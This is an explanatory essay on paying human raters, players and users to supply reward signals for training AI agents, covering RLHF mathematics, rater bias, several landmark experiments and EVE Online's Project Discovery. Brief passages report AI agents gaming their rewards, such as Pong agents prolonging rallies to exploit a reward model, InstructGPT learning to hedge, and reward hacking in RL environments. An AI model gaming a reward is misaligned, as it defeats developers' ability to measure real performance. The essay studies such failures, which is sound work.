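# Paying people for feedback as a source of reward for training AI agents

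## How a human judgement becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, some procedure scores what it did with a number called the reward signal, and training adjusts the system to do more of what scored well. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, whether in a game, in a computer program or with a robot's arm. An agent needs a reward to learn this way, but for many tasks nothing supplies one automatically, so developers pay people to judge what the agent did. The word "rater" covers all such people, including hired workers, players of a game, and users of an app or a chatbot.

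Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe the standard formal model in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward and the new state. Training looks for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the largest expected total reward over an episode. A discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones, though the agent may still do best by accepting a small reward now to get a larger one later. The model doesn't specify where the reward comes from, so it can be a game's score or a person's opinion, and training pushes the agent equally hard towards either.

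### What text lacks and what a test can check

The language models inside most current agents first learn to predict text that people have written. That text contains no score for an action that nobody has taken before. A model can learn from thousands of forum posts how programmers talk about fixing a bug, but none of those posts contains an assessment of the fix the model has just produced.

The corpus is also finite. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the stock of public human-written text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens (a token is about 0.8 of an English word). It projects that the largest training runs could use all of that before 2030 if current trends continue. A fuller 2024 analysis, *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when the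 stock would be fully used, and a date of 2028 if developers choose the balance of model size and data that gets the most from their computing power. Developers who train smaller models on more data would run out sooner.

The date is a rough estimate, and Epoch has changed it before. Its 2022 paper projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections of books and papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm. Epoch also doesn't expect progress to stop when fresh text runs out, since developers can use images, video and machine-generated data. But even an unlimited supply of text would not provide a score for the new action.

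For some tasks, a program can do the scoring. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, an essay from December 2024, argued that nearly all further progress would depend on cheap and plentiful signals of quality, and ranked fields by how quickly and cheaply they provide them. Games ranked highest because the simulator is perfect and someone wins. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can tell whether a proof is valid, and in programming, a developer can run tests. Both are harder to learn from than chess, since a failed check gives no hint of how to succeed. Writing had no such checker, so nothing could settle which of two essays was the right one. Accordingly, OpenAI's o1, then the newest reasoning model, had improved a great deal in maths and code but hardly at all in prose. Feedback from the physical world was even slower and more expensive.

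The essay is now best read as a statement of the problem as it stood at the end of 2024. The first version credited o1's gains to supervision of each step of reasoning, but its author added a correction within weeks, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a reward for the final answer was enough. This allowed a small amount of human work to support much more training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 model's reasoning on tens of millions of tokens of checkable human-written material, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts.

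Automatic checks have spread beyond maths and code. According to IEEE Spectrum, laboratories are investing billions in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent can try a task and a program can grade it. Epoch AI interviewed people in this trade and found strong growth in office tasks such as navigating Salesforce, filing reports and handling spreadsheets. They named reward hacking, where a model games its grader, as a top concern. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), reinforcement learning kept up the pace of progress in 2025 when good web text was running short, but what a model learns this way still carries over to other tasks only to a fairly limited extent.

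If that is right, skill at tasks with a checker will not automatically transfer to tasks without one. A test suite cannot measure whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether a companion in a game is good company. A second AI model can sometimes judge such things, but otherwise a person has to.

### Demonstrations and evaluations

Companies pay people for two different contributions to training, and press coverage tends not to distinguish them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Wash dishes, train AI, get paid* describes a homemaker, Cho A-ra, who films herself washing dishes and tidying the refrigerator. For every ten minutes of footage, an app gives her points that she can exchange for 1,000 won (about $0.75) in cash. She made about 50,000 won in a month, or a little over eight hours of video at that rate. Another worker, wired to a computer in a laboratory, performs tasks such as picking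 up objects so that the data company Crowdworks can use the movements to train robots.

These are demonstrations, or examples for a model to imitate. The subject here is evaluations, which are judgements of something the agent itself did. Flitto, a Korean translation service, pays users for both. They earn a few dozen won for recording a sentence, which is a demonstration, and also for reviewing an AI system's transcription, which is an evaluation.

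Imitation alone cannot take an agent beyond the demonstrator's skill. Forethought describes developers pushing towards that limit by paying experts, including a reported OpenAI project in which former investment bankers build financial models as examples. Evaluations can in principle take an agent further, because judging work tends to be easier than producing it. Educating Silicon observes that recognising a good book is much easier than writing one. Evaluations also cost less to scale up. PBS (2024) reported Epoch's view that paying millions of people to write new text is unlikely to make economic sense. A judgement is quicker to give than a text is to write, and a developer can use a modest number of judgements to train a model that produces as many more as the agent needs.

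### From comparisons to a reward model

The simplest design would have a person score every action as the agent takes it. Kaufmann and colleagues list three problems with this: people find it hard to give consistent numbers, their time is expensive, and an agent in training needs far more rewards than they could give. Developers therefore put a model between the raters and the agent. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually repeats five steps.

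1. The agent acts for a while, at random or with whatever skill it already has, and the developer stores records of what it did.
2. The developer selects pairs of records to show to raters, because there are always more records than anyone can judge.
3. A rater looks at each pair and says which of the two is better. This judgement is a comparison.
4. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' comparisons. It takes in one output or stretch of behaviour and returns one number.
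5. The agent trains against the reward model, which scores it in the raters' place, and its new behaviour provides the records for the next round.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites Christiano and colleagues (2017) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) among the works behind this recipe for language models. The recipe lets raters work slowly and see only a fraction of what the agent does. However, a developer cannot buy all the feedback at the start, because as the agent learns, it begins to do things that no rater has seen.

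Comparisons are the usual currency because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, people often find them easier than scoring and make them more reliably. (Some buyers ask for more, such as marks against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.) Somebody still has to turn "this one is better" into a number. The standard tool is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each option has a hidden reward, r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

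P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. The chance that a rater prefers the higher-reward response rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. The reward model is often a language model with one extra output that gives a single number at the end of a response, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all comparisons. This amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

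Suppose that 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 of them choose A. The quantity to minimise is −70 log P − 30 log(1 − P), and its lowest point is at P = 0.7. Solving the formula for the gap gives

rA − rB = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

The votes determine only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit these votes exactly as well as 100.85 and 100, so a high reward is not evidence that an answer is good. The raters would still have chosen one if both answers were terrible.

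The 70% could come from raters who all lean slightly towards A, or from two camps, one of which always prefers A and the other always B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two options cannot separate such groups, and that a buyer who wants to identify them needs rankings of three or more. Preferences can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of rewards can represent them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the formula does not allow for ties and reduces every kind of merit to one number, so a safe but useless answer and a useful but risky one are scored on the same scale.

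### Careless raters and biased raters

If a fifth of the raters click at random and the rest still split 70 to 30, the share for A becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. The gap falls to ln(0.66 / 0.34), which by coincidence is also about 0.66. A still ranks above B, and would unless every rater clicked at random, but the signal is weaker. Telling 66% from an even split takes roughly 1.6 times as many comparisons as telling 70% from an even split, so the random clicks cost the buyer more than the fifth of the budget spent on them.

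Random clicking shrinks the reward gap most when the preference is strong. If 99% of attentive raters prefer A, the true gap is 4.6, and the same random clickers cut it to 2.1. An agent that has to weigh a large benefit against a small one may then give the large one too little weight, even though the reward model ranks them correctly.

A bias that many raters share does a different kind of damage. Suppose B is the longer answer, and some raters pick the longer answer without reading either. The rest split 70 to 30 for A, as before.

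| Share of raters who do not read | If they click at random: share for A, reward gap | If they pick the longer answer: share for A, reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 0.85 | 70%, 0.85 |
| One fifth | 66%, 0.66 | 56%, 0.24 |
| Two fifths | 62%, 0.49 | 42%, −0.32 |

Once raters who pick by length make up more than two sevenths of the total (about 29%), the gap changes sign and training pushes the agent towards the worse answer. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because it only makes the reward model more likely to rank the worse answer higher.

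Length bias is familiar, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists it among the standard defects of reward models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that raters may also reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues add examples from survey research, where respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked, favour the first or last item on a list, or tick the same box all the way down. That last habit can produce either noise or bias, depending on how the buyer lays out the screen. A rater who always clicks on the left is choosing at random if the program shuffles the two answers, but votes for the new version of the agent every time if it always appears on the left.

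There is some evidence that training tolerates random noise in the labels. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise altered 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels. The trend that the researchers' theory predicted still appeared, though the fit was a little looser, and they suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons. But they drew the noise from the Bradley-Terry model itself, and that kind is easier to tolerate. We can infer little from the result about errors that all lean the same way.

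A buyer can also estimate how far to trust each rater. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes versions of the formula that multiply the reward gap by a number for each person, which is positive for a reliable rater, zero for someone who clicks at random, and negative for someone who systematically reports the reverse. These numbers come from comparing raters with one another, and reversing the sign of every rater's number and every reward leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The buyer therefore cannot tell from the votes alone whether the majority is right, and a bias that nearly everyone shares looks like a true preference. To catch such a bias, the buyer needs outside information, such as a question whose answer is already known.

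Careful raters may also want something different from what the buyer wants. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which freelance workers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, chose the best of four texts. They agreed with the researchers' choices 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small subset, which suggests that the task itself caused some of the disagreement.

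### What counts as payment

Raters receive cash, platform currency or free service as payment. Cash is paid by the hour or by the task. Platform currency means credits, points, coins or tokens that a game, app or site issues, whether or not the holder can exchange them for cash. The points for Cho's chore videos can be exchanged for cash, while a Flitto user spends the earnings on about two coffee vouchers a month. A company may spend very little to issue its own points, but somebody has to pay for whatever users buy with them. Free service is a looser form of payment, in which a user gives judgements in return for using something that costs money to run, such as a chatbot.

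It is not very clear how much the form of payment affects the quality of judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues cite studies in which people who care about a task do it better than people who do it for a reward, and in which payment sometimes worsens performance. They knew of no study that had tested this directly for RLHF.

In each case, we should ask who supplies the feedback, who funds it, and what behaviour the payment rewards. People at home film the chore videos, companies that want training data fund them, and the payment rewards minutes of film, so people earn more by washing dishes slowly. A flat fee per comparison rewards the number completed, so raters earn the most by clicking without reading.

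## Hired raters who trained agents in games and simulated rooms

For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind hired contractors to teach agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They wanted to know whether people who knew nothing about the algorithm could supply the whole reward without spending an impractical amount of time. Researchers had trained agents on human ratings before, but on much simpler tasks, and in some of those experiments the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback. A person can't give feedback throughout the thousands of hours of play that an Atari agent may need.

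### Atari games and simulated robots

The team chose seven Atari games and eight robot tasks that already had a score, and hid the score from the agent. They blacked out the part of the screen that shows a game's points. They also removed or concealed the early endings that follow a fall or a lost life, since an agent could have inferred from them that it had done badly. The researchers could still see the score, so they could compare what an agent learned from people with what it would have learned from the score.

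Each contractor received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and each judgement took three to five seconds. The contractor could choose either clip, declare a tie, or click "can't tell", in which case the researchers left the pair out. In Pong, good play meant knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle. For the Hopper robot, it meant moving to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before they judged it.

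The reward model added up its predicted rewards over each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. The team modified the formula by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of choosing the better clip at 95%, however large the gap between the totals. Without this cap, one accidental answer on an obvious pair would count as strong evidence that the model's predicted rewards were wrong.

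To choose which clips to show, the team trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons collected so far. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had the three models predict the rater's choice, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most, so that their time would go to pairs where the predictions were uncertain. This did not work reliably, and on some tasks it gave worse results than picking pairs at random.

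With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as when trained on the true reward, though they improved less steadily. The researchers also built a simulated rater, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true score. Depending on the task, feedback from people ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a robot called Ant, where people did better. The researchers had told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which guided learning better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

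Atari was harder, and each game took 5,500 human comparisons. With the simulated rater, agents matched or nearly matched true-score training on BeamRider and Pong. They reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal without reaching it. On most games, agents trained by human raters did about as well as those trained by the simulated one, or slightly worse. Qbert and the racing game Enduro were exceptions. On Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, agents trained by people did better than those trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, whereas the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

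These comparisons are somewhat rough. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, and one of the researchers replaced the contractors on two robot tasks for lack of time. There is even less evidence for tasks with no score, which are the reason to use the method. The Hopper robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. But the researchers gave that feedback themselves, so we don't know how well contractors would have done.

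Feedback also had to continue during training. The team collected a first batch on the behaviour of an untrained agent (a quarter of all comparisons for the robots, 500 for Atari), then asked for comparisons less and less often as the agent improved. When they collected everything at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents exploited what it missed. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. An untrained agent misses many balls and wins few points, so its clips probably showed little about how to win them. The team ran this test with the simulated rater, whose answers were always correct, so more careful raters would not have prevented the failure.

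The raters' working hours affected the agents' training. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. The researchers suspected that, because raters worked unevenly, the Atari comparisons were concentrated on narrow stretches of play. They estimated that human labour for an Atari agent already cost about as much as the computing.

### Marks of progress in the Playhouse

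DeepMind's next agents had to follow conversational instructions in the Playhouse, a simulated house with several rooms. One player, the setter, types requests or questions for the other, the solver, to carry out or answer. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the team explained that it first trained agents to imitate human players because it expected people to be more willing to keep instructing an agent with some rudimentary intelligence than one that moved at random. It left training on rewards for later.

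That followed a year later in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). The team first had to change what it asked of raters. Unlike two clips of Pong, two Playhouse episodes may differ in the room, the request and the whole conversation, which makes it hard to say which is better. So the raters watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. If the setter had asked for the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, the solver got a positive mark for entering the bedroom, another for picking up the duck, and a negative mark for picking up something else. Raters left 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had marks from only one rater.

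The researchers then turned these marks into comparisons between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. If all the marks between two moments are positive, the rater counts as preferring the later one, and if they are all negative, the earlier one. From these comparisons the reward model learns a value U for each moment, given everything that has happened so far. The agent's reward is the change in that value:

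reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

If U rises from 0 to 1 when the agent lifts the duck and falls back to 0 when the agent drops it, the two rewards are +1 and −1. The agent therefore gains little by repeatedly lifting and dropping the duck.

The team also created artificial mistakes by swapping in an instruction or a reply from a different episode in about a third of the episodes. This gave the reward model examples of behaviour that was competent but unrelated to the request. To train the agent, they replayed recorded instructions from real setters and had the agent respond with new actions. Because the setters were recorded, they couldn't answer the agent's questions, so it got little practice in asking for clarification.

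In live tests, people gave the trained agent instructions for five minutes and judged that it succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time. An agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse. On an automatic test of putting one named object next to another, more imitation training did not raise the success rate, while training on the human marks roughly doubled it. The agent trained on human marks also beat an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many parameters. It improved much more at moving things around than at answering questions.

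The team repeated the whole cycle on the tower-building task. They collected and marked 55,000 episodes from the imitation agent, trained a better agent, and then did the same with 66,000 episodes from the new agent. After the second round, the agent scored higher than human players. This supports the finding from Pong that fresh feedback is worth paying for, although a preliminary attempt at a question-answering task showed a weaker gain, as other language tasks did.

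Abramson and colleagues point out that raters notice what looks like progress at that moment, and that the method gives every mark the same weight. If an agent has to take something off the shelf to make room for the duck, a rater may mark that as a mistake. The agent may then learn to avoid the step even when it's the only way to finish the job.

### Minecraft tasks with no score

The MineRL BASALT competitions used paid judgements to rank finished agents. Over two years, entrants built agents for four tasks in Minecraft, an open-ended building game. The tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen and lure a pair of animals into it, and build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village. The agent sees only the screen and acts through the keyboard and mouse. None of the tasks has a score, and an agent could easily raise a crude substitute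 score without doing the task. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) suggest counting right clicks to estimate roughly how many blocks a player has placed, but warn against training an agent to increase the count.

For the 2022 contest, the organisers paid 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make 3,049 comparisons. Workers needed at least 10,000 completed tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 99%, and had to pass a quiz about Minecraft. They watched two players attempt the same task from the same starting point, answered several specific questions (such as which player seemed more human), and chose the better player overall. They also had to give a written reason of at least 100 characters.

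The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, Microsoft and Encultured AI funded this work, which cost $14,849.16. The organisers paid a flat $3.75 per comparison because they expected each one to take 15 minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. Workers took about five minutes, so they earned about $44 an hour. They may have rushed, or the estimate may have been generous. The second explanation seems more likely because their written reasons averaged about 200 characters, twice the minimum. The organisers still had to exclude some workers, including people who gave the same answer every time.

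They turned the comparisons into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that estimates players' skill from match results and reports how uncertain each estimate is. The program used that uncertainty to decide which two players to show next.

| Player | Normalised rating |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the top-ranked entry | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, the second | 0.13 |
| Simple imitation agent | −0.32 |
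| Agent acting at random | −1.35 |

The specific questions were also useful. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players', but it chose poor locations and took poor photographs. Checking only whether a waterfall existed would have missed this. The answers need careful interpretation, though. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do well on avoiding harm, presumably because an agent that accomplishes nothing does little damage.

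The contest was meant to encourage learning from human feedback, but the two leading entries did not rely on comparisons for training. GoUp's team divided each task into steps by hand and used image recognition to find the goal. UniTeam's agent searched recordings of human play for the most similar situation and copied what the person did. The paid comparisons were made after the entries were finished and could not have been used to train them, so the contest provides evidence about judging agents but little about training them. The organisers published the comparisons partly so that others could build reward models.

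### A small team of raters for text

By the time of the Playhouse experiment, OpenAI had already applied the 2017 method to language models. Text is easier to compare than behaviour in a house, because a model can answer the same prompt several times. But in the first attempt, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found the low agreement between researchers and Scale AI's workers described earlier, even though the researchers had supplied about 100 example comparisons. They also warned against testing a model on the same pool of raters who had trained it. A good result shows that the model has fitted those raters' judgements, including their quirks, but not whether the judgements capture what the researchers care about.

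Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, chose their raters more carefully. They were training InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, and hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Candidates labelled texts for sensitive content and ranked answers by quality, with a rough threshold of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels on each test. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7, with a rough threshold of 6. Candidates then said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this answer to try to cover a range of them. The researchers made the final choice partly by subjective judgement.

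The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, so each rater provided much more data than by judging one pair at a time. But comparisons from the same prompt are not independent, and when the team shuffled the comparisons from all prompts, the reward model overfitted (learned the examples too closely to predict new ones well). The team solved this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together.

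The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. So the screening did not produce a team with unusually high internal agreement, which is perhaps unsurprising, since it selected for agreement with the researchers and sensitivity to harm. These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower 38% and 46% from 2019, because those raters chose the best of four texts, and chance agreement is much higher with only two options.

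The second group's choices partly answer the warning from 2019, because these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. They had therefore learned preferences that other raters shared, at least among people whom the same companies recruit for the same kind of work.

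It is harder to say what the raters' choices represented. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. For most comparisons, OpenAI paid only one contractor, to save money. The contractors followed OpenAI's instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The instructions put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could prefer different answers in the two stages while following the instructions.

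Some of these instructions probably affected how the model answered questions. OpenAI had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and its answer was that nobody could accurately predict it, followed by several possibilities. The researchers suspect that the raters rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same.

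The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues accept that the training reflects the preferences of a specific group, and they do not claim that it was the right one. Raters within that group preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

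InstructGPT, however, gave one answer and received one reward per episode, so a rater could see everything that counted towards the reward. Someone watching a Playhouse agent had to guess whether a step would help later. The success with text is therefore limited evidence that a similar team could train an agent to do long tasks.

### Programs that grade acting agents

In the office simulations that have recently attracted heavy investment, a program grades the agent, so the developer doesn't have to pay people for new ratings each time the agent changes. This avoids the expense seen in the Pong and tower-building experiments. Human judgement is then most useful where a program's grade and a user's opinion might differ.

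The Playhouse team trained an agent on programmed rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. It performed well on those tasks but struggled when people made requests in their own words. The team's standard agents had only 71 million parameters and the six tasks were narrow, so agents built on today's language models may generalise much better. Even so, a developer cannot tell from the grader's score whether users would be satisfied, and has to let people try the agent or watch it work.

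## EVE Online and Borderlands 3: players paid in game currency

InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors, but a popular online game has hundreds of thousands of players, and its studio can pay them in a currency it issues. Since March 2016, the Icelandic studio CCP Games has paid players of EVE Online, a space game it launched in 2003, for scientific work they do in a mini-game called Project Discovery. Massively Multiplayer Online Science (MMOS), a company that puts research tasks into commercial games, proposed the project, according to PC Gamer's *How Eve Online players are helping medical science*.

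The players sorted data for scientists and did not reward AI agents. Project Discovery still helps show whether a studio can get careful judgements from a crowd by paying in platform currency, because its first payment rule failed within days and the studio had to replace it.

### Sorting images of cells

The first client was the Human Protein Atlas, a research programme that maps where proteins are in human cells. Sullivan, Winsnes and colleagues report in *Deep learning is combined with massive-scale citizen science* (2018) that 322,006 players made nearly 33 million classifications in one year, or about 100 each.

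Each image showed cells in which a green stain marked one protein. The player identified the green parts of the cell by choosing one or more of 29 categories. EVE University's *Project Discovery*, a guide on a player-written wiki, explains how to tell the categories apart. Mitochondria look like spaghetti. "Nuclear bodies (few)" means up to five spots in the nucleus, and "nuclear bodies (many)" means more than five. The cytoplasm, which fills the cell outside the nucleus, was among the easiest to recognise.

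New players took a tutorial and then classified ten example images. After that, the game mixed images that still needed a label with training images whose answers the project already knew. Tasks with known answers are called golden questions when a buyer uses them to test raters. In Project Discovery, players also learned from them, because they saw immediately whether they had been right.

### Pay that depended on accuracy

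Every player had an accuracy rating, shown as a percentage, which set the pay for each image in ISK, EVE's main currency. A rating of 50% earned 50,000 ISK per image, less a tax that went to the player's corporation (an in-game company of players). The rating could not rise above 99%, according to Yadaryon Vondawn (2016), in *The state of Project Discovery continued*, a player's forum post with monthly statistics, and a player below 30% earned no ISK at all. Between those limits, the rule was roughly

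pay per image = accuracy rating in % × 1,000 ISK

A mistake therefore slightly reduced the player's reward for every later image until their rating recovered. A player whose rating fell from 80% to 79% earned 1,000 ISK less per image.

Players also collected badges, ranks and a second currency called Analysis Kredits, which they could spend on clothing and other items in a special shop. Linzi Campbell, who worked on the project at CCP, told PC Gamer that she had expected players to need weeks to afford the most exotic items. CCP released the feature at about midday, and by two in the morning one player had unlocked everything. Players who had unlocked everything had little reason to want more Kredits, so ISK became their main incentive to continue.

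The ISK was worth more to some players than to others. One player who replied to Yadaryon Vondawn estimated that a reasonably skilled person could earn about 10 million ISK an hour, and thought this was fine for beginners. Earning that much at the top rate would take about 100 images an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Another player, who used a free account, earned more from Project Discovery than from hunting computer-controlled pirates. Players who could earn more elsewhere presumably took part for the science, the badges or the novelty. CCP could issue the ISK itself, though it is harder to say what that costs a studio. According to EVE Online's *Project Discovery* page, the project received funding from the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme.

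### How everyone came to answer "cytoplasm"

Most images had no known answer, and CCP at first judged players' answers to these by consensus. If enough players chose the same category, the ratings of those who chose it went up and the others' ratings went down. This was a consensus bonus, which is extra pay for giving the same answer as most other raters.

Problems appeared within three days of the launch. EVE News 24 (2016) reported on 11 March that some players were rushing through the images without examining them, and that their votes caused the game to mark correct answers as inaccurate. For example, if twelve players see an image of the Golgi apparatus, a small structure beside the nucleus, and eight of them click "cytoplasm" after a glance, the four who looked properly are in the minority. Their ratings fall and they earn less for the next image, so they would do better to guess what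 the others will click.

"Cytoplasm" was a good guess. EVE University listed it among the structures that appeared most often, and it was often partly right because one image could show several structures. Campbell said it became the most popular answer because players found it the easiest to recognise. When CCP presented Project Discovery at its annual fan convention that spring, viewers of the live stream filled the chat with "CYTOPLASM!" Some players may have chosen it deliberately as a safe guess, while others may have learned from their ratings that it was usually correct. The payment rule rewarded both groups for choosing it.

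On 21 March, CCP announced in *Project Discovery*, a notice on the game's forum (CCP Wonderboy, 2016), that community consensus would no longer count towards the accuracy rating and that players would get more training images instead. CCP said this would make the feature harder to exploit, and it also reduced the load on MMOS's servers. The change was due to take effect that afternoon, with an update to the players' own software after Easter.

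Players found the weakness in the new rule within a day. One player, Keta Min, pointed out that people gaming the system no longer had any reason to answer correctly on images that didn't affect their ratings. They had been clicking "cytoplasm" on these and could now click anything. Another player asked how they would know which images counted. Keta Min answered that the sample number was a hint, and that the training images tended to be much clearer than the rest. A third player had noticed that every training image seemed to show either the nucleus or the nucleoli, which are small round structures inside it. CCP replied that it had already prepared a change to hide the sample number until the player had answered, and the third player soon reported that the training images had become more varied.

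Golden questions make players take care over every image only if players can't tell which images are the golden ones. Campbell said that a training image came up once in every ten or fifteen. A player who could recognize it could answer that one carefully and click through the rest at full pay.

CCP described the change as only a first step toward improving data quality. It would be hard to tell how well the change worked from the players' average accuracy, because everyone moved to the new rule at once and many players left over the following months. According to Yadaryon Vondawn's figures, Project Discovery paid out 340 billion ISK in March 2016 (when it ran for only 24 days), 177 billion in May and 76 billion in August. If careless players were more likely to leave, average accuracy would have risen even if no one had improved.

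Players could still sometimes spot the test images. In January 2017, another player in Yadaryon Vondawn's thread claimed to recognise an image with a known answer about 90% of the time. This player thought the remaining unsolved images were mostly dark and blurry by then, because the game had retired those on which players agreed.

### Votes, consensus and F1

Although the project stopped paying for agreement, it still used agreement to label the images. When enough players agreed on an image, the project sent the result to the Human Protein Atlas, according to PC Gamer. Using agreement this way is much safer than paying a consensus bonus, because a player who expects the others to click "cytoplasm" gains nothing by copying them. The votes are therefore more independent, and a majority of independent votes is better evidence than any single vote.

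Sullivan and colleagues measured their final image classifier with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the classifier assigned).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1. If an image shows both cytoplasm and nucleoli, a player who answers only "cytoplasm" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A player who ticks all 29 boxes on the same image has perfect recall but a precision of 2/29, and scores 0.13.

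The researchers used deep learning to build a classifier called Loc-CAT. They then combined deep learning with the players' labels, and the resulting classifier scored 0.72. How much the players added depends on what the software scores without their labels. The players also identified patterns that the Atlas had not previously annotated, which a classifier trained only on the existing labels could not have learned to recognize by name.

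The score of 0.72 is for people and software together, so we can't tell from it how accurate the crowd's own answers were. The players did a job that normally requires training in cell biology, so they might do better at judging behaviour in a game they know well. But they also had example images beside every category, which people judging an agent might not have.

### Planets, blood cells and cancer

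In 2017, Project Discovery switched to searching for planets outside the solar system. Players looked for small dips in a star's brightness that might mean a planet had passed in front of it. EVE University explains that only graphs with a settled answer affected a player's accuracy rating, while undecided graphs paid the same as a successful answer. Some answers were settled by agreement among earlier players. If many of them made the same error, the game could therefore still judge later players against it, but players could no longer raise their rating by joining a majority that was still forming.

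nosygamer (2018), a player who reached level 500, had by then collected just over 1.5 billion ISK with a rating of 99%. At no more than 99,000 ISK per graph, that represents at least 15,000 graphs. The game also gave out ship decorations at each level.

The third phase began in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It uses data from flow cytometry, which measures individual cells as they pass through a laser beam. Players see the measurements as a cloud of dots and draw polygons around clusters that seem to belong to the same type of cell. Laboratory specialists do this by hand, but the work is slow and they often disagree. After three months, the scientific partners reviewed players' submissions and CCP refined the task, according to an EVE Online announcement. In 2024, the project extended the work to cancer and other diseases of the immune system.

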